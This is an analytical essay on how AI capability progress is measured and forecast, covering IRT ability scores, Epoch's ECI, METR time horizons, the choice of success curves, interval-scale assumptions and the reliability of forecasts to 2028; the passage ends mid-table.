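Progress among networks of a fixed size has been uneven across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the 98th-percentile score of models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In log-odds, the gains are 6.2 and 1.8. Some of the gains may come from training networks of the same size on more data, which uses more compute, but more data would help on both benchmarks.

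The most direct test uses IRT abilities themselves. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, analysed 6,612 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different stages of training. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, and developers had trained them on 25 different mixtures of data. Truong and colleagues estimated ability from the probabilities that the models gave to the correct answers on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that ability rose linearly with log compute, with a separate slope and starting level for each mixture:

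θ = a · log(compute) + b

Here a is the slope for a mixture of data, not the discrimination of a task. The approach did not produce useful predictions on the BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande benchmarks. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being so similar in difficulty and discrimination that they provide little information about differences in ability.

Truong and colleagues compared the direct rule with an older approach, which first fits the loss as a power law that levels off at a minimum and then fits success as an S-curve in the loss. Ability has a maximum under the older approach, because no amount of compute can push the loss below its minimum, but it rises forever under the direct rule. The two approaches therefore predict different abilities at very large amounts of compute, even if they fit small models equally well. Truong and colleagues judged them by how well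 they ranked data mixtures at the largest size, 1 billion parameters. The direct rule did as well or better on seven of the ten benchmarks, but a good ranking at that size does not show which curve is right for vastly larger models.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* tested the rule on running time instead of training compute. In its main version, curves fitted to the earlier part of each run predicted later scores with an average R² of 0.84 and a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points when assuming no further improvement. The extrapolation was short, for instance from 8 hours to 12. Average scores rose steadily, but the share of models still improving on a task fell by 35 percentage points between the first and last intervals.

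### What would bend the line

Slower growth in compute would have the most predictable effect. If compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, its contribution would drop from 0.27 units to 0.12, and the total slope from 0.57 to 0.41. The slope would fall by between 19% and 31%, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k. The drop could be larger, since researchers also need compute for the experiments they run to find better methods.

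A change in k would also bend the line. Suppose a new method raises k from 0.168 to 0.20 and matches the old one at some small amount of compute. The new method would be ahead by 0.22 units with a thousand times that compute and by 0.44 with a million times. Each further year of fivefold growth would then add 0.32 units instead of 0.27. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found signs that better methods do help more at larger scales. For tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, far below an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether k changes, and they could not explain why Llama 3.1 had a much lower k than its predecessors.

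Total compute is already a poor guide to the ability of reasoning models, because developers train them with reinforcement learning after the initial stage, which can greatly improve a model while adding little to the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as its initial training, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. If o1 had the same 3.75% ratio and o3 differed only in using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute, total compute would have risen by a third, which is worth 0.05 units in Ho and colleagues' equation. The actual gain was 0.23 units, so the other 0.18 would count as better methods, even though much of it may have come from compute.

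GPT-5 is a more extreme case because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier, yet its ability is 0.56 units higher. In the equation, b therefore rises by slightly more than 0.56 units, an increase that usually takes nearly two years.

Reinforcement learning might not follow the logarithmic rule for long. Khatri and colleagues fitted the success rate on held-out mathematics problems as

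success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain and B the steepness. If R₀ were 0 and A were 1, the log-odds would be exactly B · log(C / C_mid), a straight line in log compute. But the ceiling was well below 1 and depended on the training recipe. One recipe levelled off at 52%, and a change in the numerical precision of one layer raised that to 61%. With a ceiling of 61%, the log-odds can never exceed 0.45. The curve predicted the results of doubling one long run quite accurately. It covers a single model on one set of problems, but it suggests that steady gains from reinforcement learning require better recipes or larger models as well as more compute.

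AI systems could also speed up the research that raises b. If Anthropic's progress had been split between compute and methods as the frontier's was, and its compute had kept growing fivefold, its methods would have had to improve 2.7 times as fast to produce the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated. A one-off speed-up would make the line steeper but still straight. If each gain in ability sped up research further, the line would curve upwards.

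Some of these changes could cancel out. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year while methods improved about 50% faster, the slope would barely change. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that its causes have stayed the same.

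## Whether equal steps in the score are equal gains in capability

Whether a line on a chart is straight depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Stretching the upper half of the axis turns a steady rise into an accelerating one without changing how the models rank. Calling the rise in ability scores "linear" therefore assumes that the scores form an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

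Temperature in degrees Celsius forms such a scale. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. The kelvin scale has a true zero, so doubling means something on it. Each kind of scale supports different claims:

| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Strongest claims it supports |
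|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | anything that preserves the order | A is more capable than B |
| Interval | a new zero or a new unit | the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C; progress is steady |
| Ratio | a new unit only | A is twice as capable as B; capability doubles every year |

"Capability grows exponentially" needs a ratio scale of capability, and "ability grows linearly" needs an interval scale. A benchmark score is a ratio scale only for the number of correct answers, so a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10% but not necessarily twice the capability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, where a gain of 20 percentage points means solving 60 more of the 300 problems. That gain could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from learning one skill that 60 similar problems all required. According to the essay, combining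 benchmarks may not cancel such distortions, because 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Epoch AI does not claim that everything people care about increases linearly with the ECI. Task length, for instance, roughly doubles with every 5 points.

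The claim rests on Ho and colleagues' assumption that a model's benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it. They used a logistic S-curve to smooth the transitions. The curve is almost straight between 30% and 70%, so in the middle of any one benchmark, equal gains in score count as equal gains in ability by assumption. To measure larger differences in ability, they linked benchmarks through models tested on both an old and a new one, which put the two on a common scale.

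In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the essay which argues that winning 99.9% of the time on Codeforces would not make a model a thousand times better at coding, Lewis (2026) also argues that the intervals come from the assumed curve and not from the data. The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose each benchmark b has its own rising curve, so that

success rate = F_b(θ)

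If we replace every ability θ with g(θ), where g is any increasing function, such as a cube or an exponential, and adjust each benchmark's curve to compensate, every predicted score stays the same. We could not tell the two versions apart from any set of results, even though equal steps on one scale can be unequal on the other. When psychometricians do not want to assume a particular curve, they use Mokken scaling, which ranks test-takers without specifying the distances between them.

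Fitting the same logistic curve to every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness, removes that freedom. But it requires the strong assumption that, on every benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% represents the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis considers this dubious in principle and finds that real benchmarks follow the logistic curve to varying degrees.

The assumption is more than a convention, however, because data could show it to be wrong. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark and 12%, 27% and 50% on a harder one. In log-odds, neighbouring models are about 1 unit apart on both benchmarks, so three equally spaced abilities explain all six scores. In percentage points, the gaps are 23 and 23 on the first benchmark but 15 and 23 on the second. If success rose in a straight line with ability, no choice of difficulty and slope could fit both sets of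 gaps, so these results would favour the logistic curve. According to Lewis, the chess rating system switched from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. The curve is harder to test on AI benchmarks, where results near 0% and 100% are noisy, than in chess, which has a vast record of games.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects more fundamentally that psychometrics assumes its traits are quantities without testing whether they are. One of his arguments concerns perfectly sharp questions, which everyone below a certain ability fails and everyone else passes. If model A passes the nine easiest questions and model B passes the ten easiest, the results show that B is more able, but not by how much. The distances between ability scores therefore depend on randomness in the answers, and would disappear if every question were perfectly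 sharp.

Lewis sees a possible reply, which is that a sharp question may measure ability less well because a success rate of 70% carries more information than a single pass. The reply works only if the randomness reflects ability and is not just measurement error. METR's tasks are fairly close to Michell's extreme, since models pass or fail most of them every time. METR can still space its tasks along a scale because it knows how long they take humans, information that an ordinary ability score lacks.

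### Five scores and three curves

To see how much the choice of curve can matter, suppose a developer releases one model a year and tests each on the same one-hour tasks. The success rates are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

Under the logistic curve, the log-odds are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so ability rises by equal steps. With a slope of 1 in METR's equation, each step multiplies the time horizon by e, about 2.7.

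Now suppose instead that the failure rate is constant per minute of human working time, as in the earlier example of the eight-hour task. The success rate then halves whenever the length of the task grows by one horizon:

success rate = 2^(−t/h), so h = t · log 2 / (−log of the success rate)

A success rate of 27% on one-hour tasks, for instance, gives 0.693/1.31 = 0.53 hours, or 32 minutes. The same five results then imply a different history:

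| Year | Success rate | Horizon, logistic curve | Growth | Horizon, constant failure rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8 minutes | | 20 minutes | |
| 2 | 27% | 22 minutes | ×2.7 | 32 minutes | ×1.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 hour | ×2.7 | 1 hour | ×1.9 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.7 hours | ×2.7 | 2.2 hours | ×2.2 |
| 5 | 88% | 7.4 hours | ×2.7 | 5.5 hours | ×2.5 |

Under a constant failure rate, the horizon grows faster than exponentially, so its logarithm curves upwards, but it grows 17-fold over the whole period instead of 55-fold. If the log-odds kept rising by 1 a year, the horizon's yearly growth factor would approach 2.7, and growth would become approximately exponential. The two curves therefore differ most while models still fail often.

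Under a third possible curve, the success rate rises in a straight line with ability. The yearly gains are then 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points, so progress speeds up and then slows down.

The curve matters as much as it can in this example because every task has the same length. A tester with tasks of many lengths can look directly for the length at which success falls to 50%, and so relies on the curve much less.

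### Why success might follow one curve or another

A choice among these curves needs a reason, ideally an account of how models fail. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard part. He represents a task by n_T random numbers, which stand for the difficulties of its parts, and a model by n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so

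success rate = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with odds of n_M/n_T. If n_T is proportional to task length t, the odds are h/t, which is METR's equation with a slope of exactly 1. Capability then has a natural meaning, the number of draws a model gets (n_M). If that number grows exponentially, the log-odds rise linearly.

Hilton checked the slope against METR's data. For 14 AI models, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. Errors in measured task lengths would flatten the slopes, so his account predicts values a little below 1. The slope for people was only 0.56. The board game Hex also offers some support for the account, because an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, just as a player with twice as many draws would.

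The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He models a long task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. If every minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure, the agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The resulting success curve has one parameter, the model's half-life, whereas METR's has two. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, give a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

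People's results don't fit a constant failure rate well. They succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that took an hour and a half. If their chance of failing per hour were constant, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than AI models at recovering from mistakes.

A mixture of tasks with different failure rates would also produce a slow decline. Suppose a test-taker's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Overall success falls to 50% at about 1.2 hours. At eight hours it is still 12.5%, all from the second group, whereas a single constant failure rate with the same 50% point would give about 1%.

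In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more parameter, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it declines as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The value hardly changed as models improved. The consistency of the result convinced Ord, rather than the quality of the fit, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

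After his change of mind, the line still curves upwards on a logarithmic axis. With a k of 0.6, the yearly growth factors in the example become 2.2, 2.9, 3.8 and 4.5. Changing k scales every step on that axis by the same proportion, so it cannot straighten the line.

Hilton points out that the constant failure rate account leaves out an AI model's ability to recover from small errors, and that his own account leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task. He expects a good model of success to reflect that longer tasks have both more subtasks and harder ones, but he doubts that the data can support the extra parameters yet.

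### How far the data can decide

For the ability scores behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues tried both a logistic curve and a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. Lewis notes that the clipped line had an R² of 0.868 and the logistic curve 0.864. This difference is too small to justify preferring either.

Changing the curve would alter some individual gaps, such as those between closely spaced releases, but Lewis does not expect it to change the overall pattern. Each benchmark contributes mainly through its middle range, where the curves are nearly the same. He also found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. Any fairly evenly spread scores would correlate strongly with their ranks, so this correlation is not evidence that the intervals are right.

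The data don't settle the question for task length either. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two are similar over the range where most of the evidence lies and differ mainly at the extremes. According to Ord, the length of task a model completes 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds its account of failure more plausible, and he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

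In March 2026 METR published a note on how much such choices affect its horizons. It had just corrected a mistake, a penalty on steep slopes that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note describes a more basic weakness of the logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks even though models occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures makes its slope shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon.

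More successes on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then fitted a range of alternatives, including a curve with much thicker tails, the Weibull curve, a logistic curve with one slope for all models, and several methods that assume no particular curve. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR tested how well each alternative predicted new results by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, as Hilton's account would suggest, but the Weibull curve and several others did almost as well.

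A change of 35% is small compared with the growth since 2019, but it can matter when estimating the recent pace. The doubling time of three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 assumes a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If a different curve lowers that to eight hours and leaves GPT-5 at three hours, the doubling time is 4.2 months. METR found that the choice of curve mattered most for Opus 4.6, because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

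Errors in task timing account for part of the disagreement between curves. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In a noisy set, the longest task lengths are probably overestimates, which raises the horizons of the best models. After an approximate correction for this, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes under the usual logistic curve, 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope and 6 hours 49 minutes under the Weibull curve.

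According to the note, task selection is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these curves, and often changes horizons by a factor of two in either direction. For example, excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

### Odds, hours and their logarithms

If the Rasch model is right, a lead of 1 unit in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question. The comparison between two test-takers then doesn't depend on the choice of questions, a property Rasch's followers call specific objectivity.

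Even then, equal gains could mean equal differences or equal ratios. A model line whose ability goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 has strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. Its ability rises by 1 at each step, while its strength rises by 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7. Both descriptions predict the same results. In a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Ord argues that strength is the natural quantity because the ratio of two strengths is the odds of winning. On his view, linear progress in Elo ratings is exponential progress in the underlying quantity.

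For Lewis, even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how well a model answers mathematics questions rather than its ability at mathematics, which could rise faster or slower. This is much less of a problem for chess, because being good at chess mostly means winning games.

Time horizons may also seem to avoid this problem, because hours have a true zero and a fixed unit. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* counts them among the more natural measures for that reason. Lewis objects that hours give odd results when read as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On that reading, the 426-minute step between them would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

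Any quantity that more than doubles has this property, including a country's output, so the oddity does not refute the measure. It does show how much depends on the choice between hours and their logarithm. Lewis proposes that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. Research on human response times partly supports him, because the times are usually closer to evenly spread on a logarithmic axis, and differences in ability act as multipliers. If he is right, exponential growth in horizons largely reflects how people slow down on hard tasks, and a steady rise in log h better describes the models.

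Hours are still the better unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone interested in the value of an AI system's work has a reason to prefer hours. Lewis grants this but doubts that economic value follows the horizon closely.

### Sharper benchmarks since 2024

On an ability scale made of overlapping benchmarks, the size of a step can also change where one set of tests replaces another. Testing agencies have long had this problem with vertical scaling, which links school tests across grades. Depending on the method, children's progress appears to speed up or stall as they get older, and there is little evidence showing which is right. School tests may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI, according to Lewis, has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

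He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. The ratio rises to about 2 when he removes a penalty that shrinks the slopes during fitting. Since the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time as the measured acceleration in ability, he suggests that they may have caused some of it.

Steeper slopes on new benchmarks don't distort the ability scores if the fit estimates those slopes correctly. Suppose ability rises by 1 unit a year, and the log-odds of success rise by 1 a year on old benchmarks and by 2 a year on new ones. Dividing the 2 by the correct slope of 2 recovers the true rise of 1 unit a year. If the fit shrinks the new slope to 1.5, ability appears to rise by 1.33 units a year, a false acceleration of a third. As a rough guide, an error of that size would explain only part of the near-doubling in 2024.

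A change in what the benchmarks test could distort the score more. Suppose knowledge and reasoning each rise by 1 unit a year until 2024, after which knowledge keeps rising by 1 unit a year but reasoning rises by 3. An index that always weights them equally would show the rate of progress doubling, from 1 to 2. If most of the useful new benchmarks test reasoning, the index shows it tripling. Progress does speed up in this example, but the change in tests exaggerates the speedup. Lewis is referring to this kind of shift when he describes developers and testers giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

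He extends the explanation to METR's horizons. METR's suite combines very short actions with much longer software tasks, and progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. Long tasks should separate models more sharply. If one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 99%, their log-odds on a single step differ by 0.70. On a task of 50 steps, their success rates are 36% and 61%, and the gap in log-odds grows to 0.98. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which would fit this explanation because it is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope.

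Some evidence points the other way. METR found that dropping the very short tasks changed its horizons by less than 10%. Its note concentrates on recent models, but an effect that small is unlikely to have cut a doubling time from seven months to four. Lewis also gives a harmless explanation for the rise in slopes. Most models in the data are recent, so old benchmarks are too easy for them, and a benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to 100% tends to get a shallow estimated slope. He says his case is far from conclusive because the fit may have handled the change correctly. His comparison used simple averages and a single cut-off date, and he did not refit the index on separate sets of benchmarks.

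### Several abilities instead of one

The example of knowledge and reasoning assumes that models have more than one ability, and there is good evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues describe Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same benchmark results. This method looks for the few weighted averages of the results that account for most of the variation. Two components explained most of it. The first was close to the general ability score. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

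When an index combines two abilities, the measured speed of progress depends on how it weights them. If a new generation of models improves mainly at coding, an index with many coding benchmarks will show a larger gain than one with many vision benchmarks, and neither mix is the correct one. Leaving benchmarks out also affects the score. As Lewis understands it, the ECI omits vision benchmarks when it scores a model that cannot process images. Counting them as zeros would give such a model a much lower score.

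Researchers who rebuilt the index in the summer of 2026 gave every model four abilities, with the equation

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

where each benchmark has its own weights a and its own difficulty d. They labelled the four abilities fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question-answering. They also included people as test-takers. On the scientific axis, the best models were above every group of people, up to committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, experts were still ahead. No single score could express both results.

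The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did. Part of that improvement may come from including people, whose strengths differ from AI models' strengths far more than the models differ from one another. The estimates were also unstable. Only 6% of the possible results were available, about six for the average test-taker, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. These required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and favored estimates in which each new release in a model family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

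Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one score predicts most results fairly accurately. This shows that the results lie near a line, but not how the scores should be spaced along it.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Changing the scale does not change how models rank, as long as the new scale preserves order. If GPT-5 is more able than GPT-4 on one such scale, it is more able on all of them, subject to measurement error and the choice of benchmarks. Predicted scores also depend little on the choice of scale within the range that models and benchmarks cover, because the curves that fit well there give nearly the same predictions. Outside that range, the predictions can differ greatly, as the 20-fold difference in 99% horizons shows.

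Some comparisons of speed also hold however we number the levels of capability. If one laboratory took 12 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took 24, the first was twice as fast, because both covered the same distance.

Claims that progress has sped up usually compare gains on different parts of the scale. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 compares progress at high scores with progress at lower ones. The speedup in capability is smaller than 1.9 times if a point at high scores represents less capability than a point at lower ones, and larger if it represents more.

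A sudden break is sturdier than a gradual change. Let g(θ) be the new scale. By the chain rule, its slope over time is

g′(θ) × (slope of θ)

If g is smooth, g′(θ) is the same just before and just after a break, so the ratio of the two slopes does not change. Gradual stretching of the scale therefore cannot create a sharp bend, but an abrupt change in the tests at the same moment can, which is why the new benchmarks of 2024 matter. The bend also may not have been sharp, since Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves could not rule out a smooth acceleration.

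Judgments that one gap in capability is much larger than another are also fairly safe. Lewis compares capability with democracy, which has no precise unit, though most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland. He accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the 250th power of the ECI.

The straightness of the trend is much more sensitive to how much capability each point represents. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, from the high 130s to 167. Suppose a point at the top of that range represents half as much capability as a point at the bottom, with a smooth decline in between. Progress in capability would then have slowed by half in two years, but every ranking and predicted score would be unchanged.

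## Extrapolating the line to future models

Extending a trend requires choosing a scale, although the scale doesn't need equal intervals to forecast benchmark scores or task lengths. Two forecasters who each extend a straight line, one in ECI points and one in hours, will disagree about the future even if they agree about every past result. Forecasters usually choose the scale on which past progress has been closest to a straight line.

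### From a trend line to a task length

A forecaster fits a line to the abilities of frontier models, extends it to a future date, and converts the ability on that date into a benchmark score or a task length. The line is

C(T) = C₀ + r · (T − t₀)

where C₀ is the ability at the starting date t₀ and r is the gain per year.

To predict a benchmark score, the forecaster puts C into the index's equation, score = logistic(α(C − D)). If the ECI frontier rises by 14 points in the year after GPT-6 Astra, it will reach 181 in September 2027. For WeirdML, which has a difficulty D of 145.4 and a slope α of 0.08, the predicted score is then 95%. A 5-point error in the forecast of C, in either direction, would leave the predicted score between 92% and 96%, because the curve is nearly flat there, but would halve or double the predicted time horizon.

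In October 2025 Ho and colleagues used this procedure to forecast October 2028. Three years at 0.55 units a year add 1.65 units, or three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and they put the frontier at about 4.4. Their conversion formula then gives

exp(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) = exp(11.66) ≈ 115,000 minutes

which is about 1,900 hours. They state the result as 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

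It matters whether these are calendar weeks of 168 hours or working weeks of 40. The central figure fits neither, since 1,900 hours is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. The interval settles the question. Starting from GPT-5's ability of 2.65 and using the lowest, central and highest values of the slope gives:

| Slope (units a year) | Ability in October 2028 | Horizon in hours | Calendar weeks | Working weeks |
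|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The limits of 2.6 and 30 weeks exactly match calendar weeks of 168 hours, but METR's human times count hours of work. The forecast of 17 weeks therefore means about 2,860 hours of work, or 71 working weeks of 40 hours. Reading it as four months in a job underestimates it by a factor of four.

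The formula gives an ability of 4.51 for a horizon of 17 calendar weeks, which is only 0.1 units above the stated forecast of 4.4 and 0.2 above the 4.30 in the table.

### Small errors in ability, large errors in hours

An error of 0.1 units equals about two months of progress and changes the horizon by a factor of exp(0.369), or 1.45. After three years, the confidence interval for the slope spans 0.66 units, which is an elevenfold range in the horizon. The table shows that the uncertainty in the slope accounts for the entire published interval, so the interval leaves out every other source of error.

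The forecasts are sensitive to the 3.69 in the conversion. If the formula is right for GPT-5 but the true value is 10% lower, a forecast of 48 working weeks shrinks to 25. The forecasts also depend on the starting date used to measure the slope. The slope since the break in April 2024 is 0.689 units a year, and using it instead of 0.55 raises the forecast in the central row of the table from 33 working weeks to 155, or about three years of work.

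Forecasts made directly from METR's chart are just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over two years from about 100-fold to nearly 300-fold.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

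About a year of the forecast to October 2028 has passed. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 ECI points higher. Since 20 points are about 0.84 of Ho and colleagues' units, the frontier rose by 0.71 units, or 0.67 a year, which is the top of their interval for the slope. A line rising from GPT-5 at 0.55 units a year would have reached 164 points in September 2026 instead of 167. This difference is no larger than the usual uncertainty in a pair of scores. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or 0.69 units a year, the same as the slope after the 2024 break.

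The conversion into task length has also been accurate so far. GPT-6 Astra's ability is about 3.36 on the older scale, which the formula converts to 42 hours, close to the working week that Faisal gives in describing METR's November results. Ho and colleagues calibrated the formula on models with horizons of up to about two hours, so it worked at roughly 20 times that length. The close match is partly luck, since an error of 2 index points alone would change the converted figure by more than a third.

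Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. They fitted the line to models released before September 2024 and extended it for a year. They deliberately chose the worst possible cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, and the line ended slightly too low in ability. A small error in ability can mean a large error in time horizon. If a forecaster had used the slope from before the break, 0.352 units a year, the shortfall after a year would have been 0.34 units, and the forecast time horizon for a model like GPT-5 would have been about 50 minutes instead of three hours.

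A more systematic test came from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two went directly from a model's release date or training compute to its score. The other four first predicted a measure of ability, which was either an Elo rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers or a weighted average of other benchmark results. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to the older of 38 language models and tested it on newer frontier models:

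| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Date → weighted average → score | 8.2 |
| Date → Elo → score | 9.5 |
| Compute → weighted average → score | 10.5 |
| Compute → score | 11.9 |
| Date → score | 12.5 |
| Compute → Elo → score | 19.7 |

In forecasts based on release date, predicting ability first reduced the error by up to a third. This is good evidence for the procedure over short periods. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasts three years ahead.

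Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 from dates and Elo ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, they expected 54% from models in a simple set-up and 87% from the best systems. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, far above the lower forecast and 6 points below the upper one. Their data came almost entirely from before reasoning models, and they had warned that progress might be faster than predicted. One possible reason the upper forecast was too high is that their S-curve for this benchmark levels off at 100%, whereas faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below that.

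The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was much less certain. The best guess was that models would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Forecasts of task length have missed by more. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by year-end. By 5 March, she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had since estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and ten months of the year remained. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100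 hours.

METR's November figure of about a working week is near the top of Cotra's original range and well short of her revised forecast. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours on 20 November, it would be a little over 50 hours at the end of December. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, so unreleased ones may be further along. Still, Cotra seems to have put too much weight on one noisy result when she revised her forecast.

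### What a longer forecast assumes

A line that works for a year can fail over three. The forecast for October 2028 depends on five assumptions, each of which can be tested:

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The causes of progress persist | Track spending, compute and research output |
| Ability keeps rising in a straight line | Compare the forecast with models released after the fit |
| The conversion holds for longer tasks | Time people on tasks that take weeks or months |
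| The logistic curve holds at high success rates | Run many attempts at tasks that models nearly always complete |
| Benchmark tasks represent real work | Measure success on work inside companies |

In its review of Anthropic, METR saw no sign of major obstacles to progress in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But METR had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

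Analysts also disagree about what caused the recent speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it, and attributes most of it to AI assistance. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the faster pace will last only as long as companies can keep raising their spending so quickly, but it could increase further as AI assistants improve if METR is right. iXBT reports that specialists at OpenAI still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

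### Curves that agree about the past

The straight line is one of several curves that fit METR's results. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives the dates on which four of them reach tasks of one month and of 125 years at a 50% success rate (the ranges are 95% intervals):

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
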